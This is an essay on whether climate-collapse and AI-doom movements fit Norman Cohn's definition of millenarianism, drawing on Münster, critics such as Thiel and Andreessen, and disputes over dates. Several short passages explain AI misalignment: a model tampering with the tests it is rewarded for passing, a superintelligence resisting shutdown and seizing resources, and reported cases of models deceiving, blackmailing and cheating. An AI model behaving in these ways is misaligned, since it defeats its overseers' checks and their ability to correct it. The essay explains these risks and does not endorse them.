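# The charge that climate collapse and AI doom movements are millenarian

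## Millenarianism and the two movements it is applied to

Millenarianism is the expectation that a perfected order will soon sweep away and replace the present one on earth, for the benefit of a particular group. The word comes from the Latin for a thousand. In the Bible's Book of Revelation, martyrs rise from the dead and reign with Christ for a thousand years before the Last Judgement. Early Christians often took the martyrs to mean themselves and expected the kingdom in their own lifetimes.

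Scholars later extended the word to similar hopes elsewhere. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism* (2021), an entry in an online dictionary of such movements, includes Buddhist expectations of a future Buddha and the Taiping Rebellion, which almost brought down China's Qing dynasty in the nineteenth century. Critics have since applied the word to people who warn that climate change will cause society to collapse and to people who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) will kill everyone. Whether it fits them depends a good deal on its definition, and most definitions in use derive from a single list.

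### Cohn's five tests at Münster

In *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957), a study of revolutionary sects in medieval and Reformation Europe, the historian Norman Cohn wrote that millenarian movements always picture salvation as collective, terrestrial, imminent, total and miraculous. One episode in the book that meets all five criteria is the Anabaptist kingdom of 1534 and 1535 at Münster, a town of some 10,000 people in north-west Germany. Skrimshire (2019), in *Activism for End Times*, quotes a climate campaigner who named Münster when warning where the protest group Extinction Rebellion might end up.

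Anabaptists rebaptised adults as a sign of separation from a sinful world. Most were peaceful, but the authorities killed thousands of them. In January 1534 envoys of Jan Matthys, a baker from Haarlem who claimed to receive revelations, reached Münster and began baptising. By the end of February the Anabaptists controlled the town council and had driven out the Lutherans and Catholics who refused baptism. The prince-bishop who ruled the territory had by then begun a siege. Matthys died that spring. His disciple Jan Bockelson, better known as John of Leyden, a failed merchant aged twenty-five, took over and became king in September. The town held out until 25 June 1535, when a resident let the bishop's soldiers in, according to GAMEO's *Münster Anabaptists* (1957), an article in a Mennonite encyclopedia.

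Salvation at Münster was collective in that it depended on belonging to the group when the end came, whereas Christians ordinarily believe that each soul faces its own judgement. The prophets announced that the rest of the earth would perish before Easter 1534 and that Münster alone would survive, as the New Jerusalem. They urged believers in nearby towns to move there with their families. After the expulsions, being unbaptised became a capital offence.

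It was also terrestrial, since the kingdom was to be on this earth. Storehouses were already in place, and Matthys put deacons in charge of giving the poor the property he had confiscated from the people he expelled. After two months of preaching and threats, the leaders had effectively ended private ownership of money. Cohn thinks the siege does not fully explain this, though it would have forced some rationing on any government, because the local preacher Bernt Rothmann had been holding up common property as the Christian ideal since 1533, before the siege.

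Cohn uses "imminent" to mean that salvation will come both soon and suddenly. Melchior Hoffmann, the wandering preacher whose followers brought these hopes to Münster, had said that the Millennium would begin in 1533. When that year passed, the prophets in the town spoke of Easter 1534 instead. That Easter, Matthys marched out with a handful of men, sure that God would use them to scatter the besieging army, and the soldiers killed them. The promises became more frequent and more intense under Bockelson.

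The fourth test, totality, separates millenarians, who expect a perfect world, from reformers, who want particular improvements such as lower taxes or a better bishop. The Münster Anabaptists believed they would be able to live without sin. Matthys had every book except the Bible burned. Bockelson abolished Sundays and feast days and renamed the streets. Rothmann's pamphlets divided history into an age of sin, an age of persecution and a coming age of the saints' vengeance and triumph, after which there would be no princes, no private goods and no weeping. Life in the town was nothing like this. Bockelson kept a court of about 200 in fine robes while his officials took eighty-three wagonloads of "surplus" clothing and bedding from everybody else. The Anabaptists still meet the test, because it concerns only what people expected.

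Finally, the change was to be miraculous, which for Cohn means that supernatural agencies either bring it about or help to. A movement can therefore meet this fifth test while relying on human effort, as long as it also expects supernatural help. Hoffmann had taught his followers to wait for the Millennium in peace, whereas Matthys taught that the righteous must take up the sword and prepare the way for it, and both teachings meet the test. In October 1534 another prophet promised the townspeople that five of them would be able to kill a hundred of the enemy.

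Some of the more lurid details call for caution, because hostile clerics wrote much of Cohn's source material. The only resident who survived to write an account, Heinrich Gresbeck, had shown the bishop's army the way in. The evidence for the beliefs is more reliable, because Rothmann wrote them down himself. Violence is not among the five tests, and Cohn's other examples include the Franciscan Spirituals of the thirteenth century, who gave away their wealth and looked forward to an age of prayer and voluntary poverty.

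### Millenarian, apocalyptic, or both

Apocalypticism is the expectation that the world as we know it will soon end in catastrophe, whether or not anything better follows. A movement can be apocalyptic without being millenarian, or the reverse, but many movements, including the Münster Anabaptists, have been both, which is perhaps why writers so often treat the two words as synonyms.

According to Crockford's *Environmental Millenarianism* (2017), which draws on the political scientist Martha Lee, members of the American wilderness group Earth First! believed in the 1980s that industrial capitalism would soon collapse and that a golden age would follow in which humans lived in balance with other species. Some of the founding generation later came to think that no humans would be left after the collapse. They expected much the same disaster as before, but no longer expected a better human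 world to follow it. Crockford says that their millennialism had become apocalyptic. On this usage, a person who predicts extinction and nothing afterwards is apocalyptic but not millenarian.

Not everyone keeps to this usage. *New Religious Movements*, an encyclopedia article, treats "apocalypticism" as another name for "catastrophic millennialism". That second term comes from Catherine Wessinger, a scholar of religion at Loyola University New Orleans, who sorts the whole field into two types. ("Millennialism" is her word for what Cohn calls millenarianism. Most scholars treat the two as synonyms, though Skrimshire would keep "millenarianism" for beliefs that people try to realise through political struggle.)

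Wessinger (2024), in *Why Study Millennialism Today?*, defines catastrophic millennialism as the belief that humanity is in constant decline and that the world as we know it has to be destroyed before the new one can begin. Progressive millennialism, in her definition, is the belief that things are getting better and that people who work according to a divine or superhuman plan can build the new world themselves. She arrived at the second type while writing a dissertation on Annie Besant, the British socialist who became president of the Theosophical Society, an esoteric religious movement. Besant believed that hidden Masters were guiding human progress, and from 1908 she lectured on the coming of a "World Teacher". Scholars at the time of the dissertation assumed that only believers in catastrophe had messiahs, but Besant believed in both a messiah and progress.

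Wessinger grants that the label "progressive" is slightly misleading, since the new world need not come gradually and the believers need not be politically progressive. Groups also move between the types. Those that feel persecuted tend to expect catastrophe, and those that reconcile with society often move the expected disaster to a distant date.

### The trouble with the fifth test

Cohn's fifth test requires a movement to expect supernatural intervention. The Anabaptists at Münster met it because they believed God was at work. People who warn of climate collapse or AI doom do not generally rest their case on an act of God, so the test as Cohn wrote it would exclude them. Scholars who extend the term "millenarian" to secular movements therefore either reinterpret the test in secular terms or leave it out.

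The usual translation replaces "supernatural" with "superhuman". *New Religious Movements* makes the change because some groups expect rescue by extraterrestrials, who have powers beyond ours but obey natural law. Wessinger makes the same change and loosens other tests. In her view, salvation need not be total, and it can be in heaven. For example, the members of Heaven's Gate, who killed themselves near San Diego in 1997, never hoped for a better earth and expected to board a spacecraft.

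Cohn interrogated SS men in Vienna after the Second World War, according to *Norman Cohn* in the Critical Dictionary of Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements. He came to see modern totalitarian movements as heirs of the medieval sects, with the purposes of History replacing the will of God.

Crockford's account of Earth First! leaves out the requirement of a supernatural agent. It lists five millennial characteristics: an imminent apocalypse, the end of the existing social order, an elect whose understanding sets them apart, a final stage of history, and a golden age.

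Skrimshire has doubts about applying Cohn's scheme across the centuries. If every secular demand for radical change is treated as the same old fanaticism, a critic can discredit the demand without examining its content. CenSAMM accepts secular uses of the term "millenarian" but concedes that liberal political writers have used millenarian language to dismiss rivals on both left and right as fanatics.

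Dropping the supernatural test also creates a logical problem. People at Münster believed the promises because prophets reported revelations. The remaining four tests describe only what people expect, and such an expectation could be based on a vision or on a good deal of evidence.

The defence of the looser usage is that the shape may still be informative. *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, an essay on secular hopes and fears about technology, holds that each type of millennialism brings characteristic biases. Believers may overestimate or underestimate catastrophic risks, or become fatalistic about reducing them. The essay points these biases out to separate grounded assessments of risk from the cultural baggage around them, a more modest use of the comparison than dismissing the risks. Critics of the climate and AI movements need the looser sense in any case, since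 it treats superhuman power as an optional feature of a movement.

### Four groups, two subjects

"The climate movement" and "the AI movement" each cover at least two groups of people who say different things.

The first of the climate groups consists of scientific bodies, above all the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies set up in 1988. The IPCC does no research of its own but assesses the published literature and states its level of confidence in its main findings. Governments approve the summaries line by line. Its most recent full assessment, completed in 2023, put warming at about 1.1°C above the late nineteenth-century level and attributed it to human activity. The IPCC says that losses and damages will grow with every further increase in warming, but it does not forecast the end of civilisation or human extinction.

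The climate collapse movement goes further, though its members disagree about how far. Extinction Rebellion, which began in Britain in 2018, uses mass civil disobedience to demand that governments "tell the truth" about the emergency, hand decisions to a citizens' assembly and cut net greenhouse gas emissions to zero, originally by 2025. It believes that some of the damage may already be unavoidable but that governments can still prevent a great deal, which is why it protests.

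Jem Bendell, then a professor of sustainability leadership at the University of Cumbria, was much gloomier. In *Deep Adaptation*, a paper released the same year, he concluded that near-term social collapse was inevitable, catastrophe probable and human extinction possible. He asked readers to think about what they would want to keep and what they would have to give up.

The French collapsologists take their name from a 2015 book by Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens, who proposed collapse as a field of study. They treat climate as one strand of collapse, along with energy, finance and the loss of species, and argue that a failure in one system could spread to the others. They borrow their definition of collapse from the former environment minister Yves Cochet: the process after which most people can no longer obtain basic needs such as water, food and housing, at a reasonable cost, from services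 under the law. Such a collapse would be terrible, but much less severe than human extinction.

The central idea in the AI doom movement is superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every intellectual task. No one has built one, but the worry about it starts from how developers make AI systems now. They train a large network by repeatedly adjusting it towards outputs that score well, rather than writing its behaviour by hand, and they cannot reliably tell from the finished network what goals it has picked up. For example, a system rewarded whenever its computer code passes a set of tests may learn to write good code, or it may learn to tamper with the tests. Researchers call a system misaligned when the goals it acts on differ from the ones its developers intended.

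Misalignment in a weak system is a nuisance that someone can fix. The argument is that a superintelligence would be more dangerous, because steps such as gathering resources and avoiding being switched off are useful for almost any goal. A misaligned superintelligence might take those steps at humanity's expense, and might succeed, even if it hated no one.

AI risk researchers are researchers and forecasters who take this possibility seriously enough to estimate its probability. Many of their estimates are modest, but some are very high. They work on ways to train, test and monitor AI systems, a fair number of them at the companies that build the most capable ones. In 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A person could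 sincerely sign it while putting the chance of extinction at one in fifty.

The AI doom movement thinks the chance is far higher. Its best-known statement is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California. They argue that if any company or government builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, every human being will die, and they want an international agreement to stop the work. PauseAI, a campaign group that began in the Netherlands in 2023, calls for a treaty that would halt the training of the most powerful systems until developers can show that those systems are safe. Its supporters hold a wider range of views on the odds than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

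Critics often charge one of these groups with millenarianism on evidence from another. A critic may quote a protest banner and draw a conclusion about climate science, or take Yudkowsky's near-certainty as the view of a forecaster who says five per cent. People generalised from Münster in the same way. According to GAMEO, Protestant reformers called all Anabaptists "Münsterites", including the peaceful ones, while Catholics used Münster against Protestants in general. Cambridge University Library's *The Anabaptist kingdom of Münster* describes the affair as a stick with which Catholics beat their opponents for more than a century. A feature found in one of today's four groups is no evidence about the other three, so each feature needs checking against each group separately.

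## What critics claim when they call both movements millenarian

People who call the climate and AI movements millenarian can mean at least five things, and they often mean several at once. They may mean that the movements tell a story with the same structure as those of earlier millenarian movements, or that they inherited this story from Christianity. They may also mean that people believe the story because it gives their lives meaning, or that believing it makes them violent or passive. Many critics also mean that the prediction is false.

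Each claim needs different evidence. Anyone can check whether the movements resemble millenarian ones by comparing their texts. Showing that they descend from millenarian groups takes historical work to trace how the idea passed from one group to the other. Psychologists would have to study whether the beliefs meet a need, and whether they are dangerous depends on how believers behave. Finding out whether the prediction is false requires studying the climate or AI.

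A belief's likeness to Christian belief does not prove that it descends from Christianity. Long before Christianity, Zoroastrians in ancient Iran expected a final renovation of the world in which good would defeat evil and the dead would rise. The philosopher Mikhail Minakov, in *The Prophet and the Algorithm*, thinks the idea spread from Iran to Jewish writers and from them to Christians.

An idea can also descend from a religious belief without closely resembling it. The German-Jewish philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress is a remnant of the Christian belief in redemption. Hans Blumenberg disagreed, arguing that modern thought had made a real break with theology. But if Löwith was right, the expectation that life will go on improving has the same religious origin as the expectation of catastrophe, and that origin counts no more against one than the other.

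As for the remaining claims, a nurse who volunteers in an epidemic may find a purpose her life had lacked, but the epidemic is still real. Even an accurate flood warning can cause a deadly crush. Economists regularly fail to predict recessions for reasons that have nothing to do with religion.

### Scholars and essayists who compare the two

Minakov makes four of the claims and rejects the claim of falsity. He describes AI researchers in San Francisco, a pastor near Dallas and climate scientists at a United Nations summit, and hears the same story from all of them: this age is ending, the next will be different in kind, time is short, and what we do now matters absolutely. He largely follows Löwith on descent. He suggests that people need to imagine the end because they know they will die, see injustices they cannot put right, understand their lives as stories, and have to act without knowing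 whether their actions matter. He is ambivalent about the danger, because apocalyptic hopes helped enslaved and colonised people resist but also helped Robespierre and Stalin justify terror.

Yet Minakov calls the threats genuine, and he is as hard on officials who treat climate change as a routine management problem as he is on demagogues. He wants people to treat the threats as urgent without claiming certainty.

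The likeness he describes is rather weak. A next age that is "different in kind" could be paradise or a dead planet, so his story is apocalyptic but not necessarily millenarian. He also groups the IPCC with the Book of Daniel, partly because climate scientists speak of tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes in a way that is hard to reverse. Such thresholds concern things like ice sheets and do not imply that history is about to end.

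Some writers accept that the movements resemble millenarian ones but dispute that this makes them dangerous. *Apocalypse from Below*, an article in political theory, defends apocalyptic thinking as part of the politics of the oppressed and draws on earlier defenders such as W. E. B. Du Bois and C. L. R. James.

The sociologist Aldo Mascareño (2024), in *Contemporary visions of the next apocalypse*, compares climate change and AI directly. He argues that Greco-Roman and Judeo-Christian stories about the end of the world still shape how societies respond to large, complicated problems. These stories supply a script in which a catastrophe is inevitable, yet people can avoid it by acting now. The script makes the present a time of moral decision, which gives politicians a justification for acting and institutions a reason to commit resources.

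Mascareño grants that the script gets the public and politicians involved. But he worries that it can also reduce tangled causes to a simple plot, obscure other possible futures, and encourage ritual responses in place of attempts to explain the problem. So he claims likeness, descent and a kind of danger, although the danger is bad policy rather than anything like what happened at Münster. These claims could all be true even if the catastrophe is real.

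"Inevitable yet avoidable" usually means "inevitable unless people act", which is not a contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares think everyone will die if someone builds a superintelligence, and they campaign because they think people can still decide not to build one. Extinction Rebellion's demands have a similar logic. Bendell doesn't fit this pattern well, because he thinks collapse is coming whatever people do. Nor does a forecaster who puts the risk from AI at five per cent, or the IPCC, which describes different outcomes for different levels of emissions. Doctors also tell smokers what will probably happen unless they stop, so the form of the warning is weak evidence of a religious source.

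The more loosely a critic defines the resemblance between a movement and an apocalyptic story, the less that resemblance shows. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, sets out the stages of such a story, which include a divine intervention near the end, followed by a utopia. In the secular version, the intervention can be a scientific breakthrough, such as scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid, or a change in how society regulates a technology. But if new regulation can count as the equivalent of divine intervention, almost any account of a danger and its remedy fits the pattern. Astronomers do look for asteroids that might hit the Earth, and the resemblance to Revelation is no evidence of where those asteroids are.

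Palladium's *Frontier Panic*, an essay on how AI companies and safety organisations describe their most advanced systems, gives a different account of where the AI alarm came from. It argues that the AI alarm copied the climate alarm, from which people had already learned to read scattered measurements as signs of an approaching threshold. If so, the two movements are alike because one learned from the other, and they don't count as two separate pieces of evidence for an ancient pattern.

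### Landau-Taylor's life cycle

The most detailed attempt to find a pattern without relying on religion appeared in the same magazine, Palladium, in April 2026. In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about society and industry, asks when people began to think that technology would destroy civilisation. He finds no such belief in the early Industrial Revolution. In the 1860s British intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industry would collapse, but the public took little notice. The belief first became popular after the First World War, when many people concluded that the next war would end civilisation. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, told Parliament that air power would wipe out European civilisation.

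After 1945, people tied the fears to particular technologies and expected the end within their own lifetimes. Landau-Taylor lists nuclear explosions and fallout, then overpopulation, exhausted resources and pollution, then nuclear winter, global warming and now AI.

In his account, each alarm begins with intellectuals who describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Given their assumptions, they are usually right; some amount of warming would kill everyone. Next, a few of them describe vividly how it could happen within a decade or two. Their arguments are looser at this stage, but the careful writers keep their caveats. "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, has an added note explaining that 2027 had been its writers' single most likely year and that their median estimates ran from 2028 to 2032.

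Activists, journalists and film-makers then pass on the picture without the caveats, and many people come to believe it. Some give money to the cause. Others decide not to have children, or stop saving for retirement. After twenty or thirty years most of them drift away, although nobody has refuted the original argument.

Landau-Taylor considers medieval and early modern millenarian movements as a precedent for the modern alarms about climate and AI, and decides that they only "rhyme a little bit." He thinks the psychological effects on believers are remarkably similar. But millenarians expected Christ to bring about a permanent utopia, whereas the modern alarms are about destruction caused by technology. This contrast is weaker for AI than for climate, because Yudkowsky, by his own summary, holds that an AI whose goals exactly matched human goals would create a permanent utopia.

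He therefore mainly claims that modern alarms resemble one another and that the public needs them, a "demand" that he says exceeds the supply of real apocalypses. He is more careful than his tone suggests about whether the alarms are false. He dismisses the idea that warming will make the Earth uninhabitable, and he thinks that predictions of imminent AI doom go from "possible" to "soon" without justification, even when forecasters attach numbers to them. But he also says that technology's power to destroy grows over time, and that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits.

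The life cycle is less regular than he suggests. By his own dates, global warming reached the public in the late 1980s and began to lose its hold only in the last few years, well over thirty years later. The nuclear alarm fits his timetable only if fallout and nuclear winter count as separate apocalypses. If they are one fear with changing details, it lasted for most of the Cold War.

Loss of interest is also an unreliable sign that a fear was groundless, because a warning that people act on can fade from public attention just as a mistaken one can. Landau-Taylor says that pollution stopped being frightening because engineers found ways to clean it up and most wealthy countries made industry use them.

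Newspaper records offer a partial check on the order in which these fears appeared. In *How 'apocalypse' became a secular as well as religious idea*, Bleich and Star (2024) searched the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* for articles from 1980 to 2023 containing "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic". After excluding articles about religion and entertainment, they found 9,380 that mentioned nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI.

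Nuclear war dominated until the end of the Cold War. In the 1990s climate and disease each overtook it, and by the 2010s the environment was well ahead. Covid then pushed disease up, and the first four years of the 2020s had almost three times as many such articles as all of the 2010s. AI was almost absent until 2015, but in 2023 it passed nuclear war for the first time.

This supports Landau-Taylor's point that the favourite apocalypse changes, but it is much weaker evidence of what anyone believed. An article that ridicules the "AI apocalypse" counts the same as one that predicts it, and newspapers wrote far more about AI in general in 2023. Bleich and Star treat the counts as an indicator of public concern, relying on research that found the media tend to reflect public opinion. Even if that is right, the counts measure which dangers people talked about, not how likely people thought those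 dangers were.

Counting uses of the word "apocalypse" also cannot show that either movement descends from Christian millenarianism. The word came into English from the Greek name of the Book of Revelation, but people can borrow a word without its doctrine. Bleich and Star note that secular writers rarely use it for anything with a redeeming side. They mean a disaster to avoid, while some Christians look forward to the apocalypse they believe in. The word's spread therefore shows that people use apocalyptic language, but it is very little evidence that they hold millenarian hopes.

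### Thiel, Andreessen and the editorial writers

The investor Peter Thiel makes an unusual version of the charge, because he is a Christian who takes the Antichrist seriously. In September 2025 he began a series of four private lectures on the subject in San Francisco. According to a news agency report carried by SpaceDaily and based on leaked recordings, he said that the Antichrist of this century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and "someone like Greta or Eliezer". He meant the Swedish climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose work he had once funded. He also said that a few centuries ago the Antichrist would have been a mad scientist like Dr. Strangelove, according to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*.

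Fortune (2026) reports that he calls such people "legionnaires of the Antichrist", though he does not quite say that either of them is the Antichrist. In an interview quoted in Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I*, he argues that people's default answer to every existential risk is a single world government, and that someone who talks about Armageddon "nonstop" could frighten the public into accepting one and then take it over.

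Thiel's claim is almost entirely about danger. He does not accuse the two campaigners of borrowing Christianity or needing a substitute for it. Nor does his argument require the risks to be imaginary, since a tyrant could exploit a real emergency as easily as an invented one. His argument does include a supernatural enemy, which the campaigners' arguments do not, so he comes closer to the Anabaptists than they do on Cohn's fifth test. He also describes them wrongly, since Yudkowsky wants to stop the development of superintelligence and Thunberg has spent years telling politicians to listen to scientists.

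Thiel has money at stake. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, points out that Thiel co-founded Palantir, a surveillance and data company that benefits from light regulation, and invested early in dozens of AI companies. In the opening lecture, Thiel complained that it had become "quite difficult to hide one's money". Lichtenberg thinks the theology may well be sincere but says it shuts down debate, because nobody can discuss the design of a carbon price in good faith with a servant of the Antichrist. Thiel's investments are a good reason to examine his argument closely, but they don't refute it, just as a protester's need for meaning doesn't refute a climate model.

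Other Christians have been slow to agree with Thiel. According to the National Catholic Reporter, he repeated the lectures near the Vatican in March 2026, and the Catholic universities first associated with them later denied any official involvement. Yudkowsky replied, in Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist*, that he understood authorities in several denominations to regard Thiel's view as incompatible with conventional Christian belief.

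Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, comes much closer to making all the claims at once, although only about AI. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he calls the fear of AI a moral panic. He divides those who spread it into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "Bootleggers", who stand to profit from regulation. The names come from Prohibition, when both groups gained from the ban on alcohol. He compares the believers to California's cults, including Heaven's Gate and the Manson Family. Cults can give alienated people a home, he says, but some end in violence and death. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes his phrase "apocalypse cults".

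Andreessen makes the claims of likeness, need and danger. He also thinks the prediction is false, mainly for a reason separate from the cult comparison. AI, he argues, is mathematics and code that evolution never shaped to fight for survival, so it has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He concedes that a moral panic can grow out of a legitimate concern, and that questioning people's motives is no substitute for answering their arguments.

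Andreessen's own essay is easy to read as religious. It opens by offering to "bring the good news" that AI may save the world, and later promises every child a tutor with "the machine version of infinite love". In marginal notes on the essay, Alan Jacobs complains that Andreessen describes AI as infinitely compassionate when praising it and as just code when dismissing the danger. Andreessen's test for Bootleggers also applies to investors, because if a salary from a safety organisation makes a person's warnings suspect, a stake in AI companies ought to make a person's reassurances suspect too.

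The American opinion site Issues & Insights linked climate and AI more crudely in September 2026, just after Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, made news with a warning about AI. Its article *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) opens with three quotations. Coxon says that AI can kill us all by the end of the decade. Thunberg says in 2018 that climate change will wipe out humanity unless we stop using fossil fuels within five years. The biologist Paul Ehrlich says in 1970 that 100 to 200 million people a year will starve to death over the next ten years.

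Coxon's actual post, which the editorial goes on to quote, said that those building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by then. He plainly shares much of the concern, since he added that no other human activity is as dangerous, but the editors turned his report of other people's belief into his own prediction. Thunberg's line was also second-hand. In a 2018 tweet she passed on an article about a climate scientist's warning, and the five years were the time left to stop using fossil fuels, not the time left to humanity.

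Only the word "cult" in the headline makes the religious charge. The article argues that experts have made many such predictions and been wrong, so this one is probably wrong too. Ehrlich was certainly wrong. But his failed forecast about food supply is evidence about his methods, and perhaps about alarming forecasts in general, and it is equally good evidence whether or not anyone involved resembled a prophet.

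### A warning from inside the AI industry

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, believes AI poses serious risks but objects to treating them in a religious way. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he advises readers to avoid "doomerism", meaning the belief that doom is inevitable and, more generally, "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". He thinks that some of the least sensible people got the most attention in 2023 and 2024, and that they used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. In his view, the resulting backlash polarised the subject and made sensible policy harder.

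He worries that bad advocates will discredit a good cause. He says in the same passage that the world is "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". He adds in a footnote that prophecies of salvation are unhelpful for basically the same reasons as prophecies of doom.

Amodei does not mention religion when he argues that doom is not inevitable. He objects that pessimists assume a trained AI will pursue one goal single-mindedly, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from. He still regards misalignment as a real risk, and he lists deception, blackmail and cheating among the behaviours that AI systems have already shown. Those behaviours count against Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster.

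Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that Amodei is creating a false middle ground and "striking down anyone who speaks too plainly" or sounds too strange. Amodei has an interest in this dispute, since he runs one of the companies whose work the AI doom movement wants to halt. He also does not name the people he is criticising, so it is hard to tell whether they were being religious or just blunt.

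## Imminence: how soon the end is said to come

Norman Cohn's third test is that salvation must come both soon and suddenly. Critics who apply it to climate and AI usually ask about the catastrophe instead of the salvation, and mostly about how soon people expect it. Their evidence tends to be a year, such as 2023, 2025, 2027 or 2030.

Those years refer to different kinds of event. A catastrophe date is when the disaster happens. A last-chance date is when preventing it becomes impossible, which can be long before it happens. A target date is when a government or a campaign wants some measure in place. An engineer who finds a crack in a dam might expect the dam to burst in about ten years, think that repairs will work only if they start within two, and ask the council to approve the money by June. The dam is no safer if June passes without a vote, and the engineer may still be right if it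 is standing after three years, since the burst was expected in about ten.

The prophets at Münster gave Easter 1534 as the date of the catastrophe, and when it came, anyone could see that the rest of the world had survived. A last-chance date, after which it is supposedly too late to prevent catastrophe, is much harder to check because nothing visible need happen on the day. Critics are right to be suspicious of people who keep announcing new last-chance dates, but our survival past such a date does not prove it wrong.

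### Greta Thunberg's five years

The Thunberg line that Issues & Insights printed beside Paul Ehrlich's famine forecast shows how a last-chance date can be mistaken for a catastrophe date. On 21 June 2018 Thunberg, who was fifteen and had not yet begun her school strike, posted a link to an article and quoted a sentence from it. The sentence reported a leading climate scientist's warning that climate change would kill everyone unless people gave up fossil fuels within five years. The warning sets a deadline for giving up fossil fuels but no date for the deaths, so humanity could die out in 2100 or 2300 without contradicting it.

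The scientist was James Anderson, a Harvard atmospheric chemist who helped show that chlorofluorocarbons were damaging the ozone layer. *We Have Five Years To Save Ourselves From Climate Change* (McMahon, 2018) reported a talk he gave in Chicago that January. Anderson put the chance of any permanent ice remaining in the Arctic after 2022 at "essentially zero". He thought recovery was all but impossible unless, within five years, people transformed industry on the scale of the Second World War, removed carbon from the air and reflected sunlight away from the poles. He also expected the Greenland ice sheet to collapse and raise the sea by seven metres. The report does not mention extinction, although its headline about five years "to save ourselves" made the mistake easy to make.

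A month later Grit Post, a small news site that is now defunct, rewrote the story under a headline saying that humans would go extinct "if we don't fix climate change by 2023". This was the article Thunberg shared. Anderson has since called the extinction claim a complete fabrication, according to FactCheck.org's *Viral Posts Distort Greta Thunberg Tweet Warning About Climate Change* (2023), which points out that Thunberg both spread misinformation and was a subject of it.

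Thunberg had deleted the post by March 2023, when Young reported the deletion on the conservative site The Post Millennial, under a headline claiming that she had given 2023 as the year the world would end. On the fifth anniversary of the post, Donald Trump Jr. told his followers that she had predicted the end of the world would begin that day.

*Social media posts distort 2018 Greta Thunberg tweet* (O'Rourke, 2023) explains that two errors produced this story. Grit Post changed the predicted outcome from melted ice and rising seas to the death of everyone. Thunberg's critics then treated the deadline for action as the date the world would end. Anderson made neither claim, and Thunberg repeated only Grit Post's.

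Anderson made a dated prediction, and it failed, because the Arctic still had floating ice in 2023. He told FactCheck.org that his date had assumed the rate of loss in 2018 and that Greenland's ice sheet was protecting the last 15 to 20 per cent of the floating ice. That explanation is reasonable, but when he said "essentially zero" he allowed for very little uncertainty. People went on burning fossil fuels after 2023, so anyone who still believes the sentence Thunberg shared ought to think that humanity is now doomed.

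### 2030, 2025 and "near-term"

The year 2030 became famous through an IPCC special report published in October 2018. Governments had agreed in Paris three years earlier to try to limit warming to 1.5°C, and the IPCC worked out what that would take. In scenarios that kept to the limit with little or no overshoot, global carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45 per cent from their 2010 level by 2030 and reached net zero around 2050. So 2030 was a target date based on a goal that governments had chosen.

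The same report estimated that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. The IPCC expects a world at 1.5°C to be worse than the present one and better than a world at 2°C, with no abrupt worsening in between.

Others soon turned 2030 into a last chance. Skrimshire notes that by 2019 the United Nations was claiming that eleven years remained to avert climate catastrophe. The claim is partly right, since a world that misses the 2030 figure by a wide margin will almost certainly miss 1.5°C as well. But that world could still hold warming to 1.7°C or 2°C, because each temperature limit has its own deadline and there is no single deadline for the climate as a whole.

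Extinction Rebellion's demand for net zero by 2025 was also a target date, and a far more ambitious one than the 2050 that Britain adopted. Britain did not meet the 2025 date, but that has no bearing on whether the protesters were right about the danger. Still, they picked such an early year because they believed time had nearly run out, and they caused some of the confusion about dates themselves by not always distinguishing the deadline from the disaster. The campaigner who compared them with Münster, whom Skrimshire quotes, complained of "'end of the world' slogans" and took their message to be that "this is the end".

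Jem Bendell's "near-term" collapse is different because it gives a rough date for the breakdown of society, not a deadline for cutting emissions. He thinks it is already too late to prevent that breakdown.

### AI 2027 and the forecasts since

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published AI 2027 in April 2025. The scenario follows an invented company, OpenBrain, as it uses its own AI systems to speed up the research that produces the next ones. During 2027 those systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at everything. The year in the title is therefore when superhuman AI arrives, rather than when catastrophe strikes. The scenario has two endings, and in the darker one AI kills almost everybody in 2030.

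The authors were not confident about the year either. They thought it the most likely one, but all of their medians were later. The most likely year and the median can easily differ. Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving before 2027, 20 per cent of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 10 per cent in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the running total does not pass 50 per cent until 2029, which is the median. This forecaster thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that 2027 will end without superhuman AI.

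Co-author Eli Lifland explained the choice of year in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when he and his co-authors began writing, but that median had moved later by the time they published. They also accepted that any scenario detailed enough to be useful would probably be wrong in its specifics.

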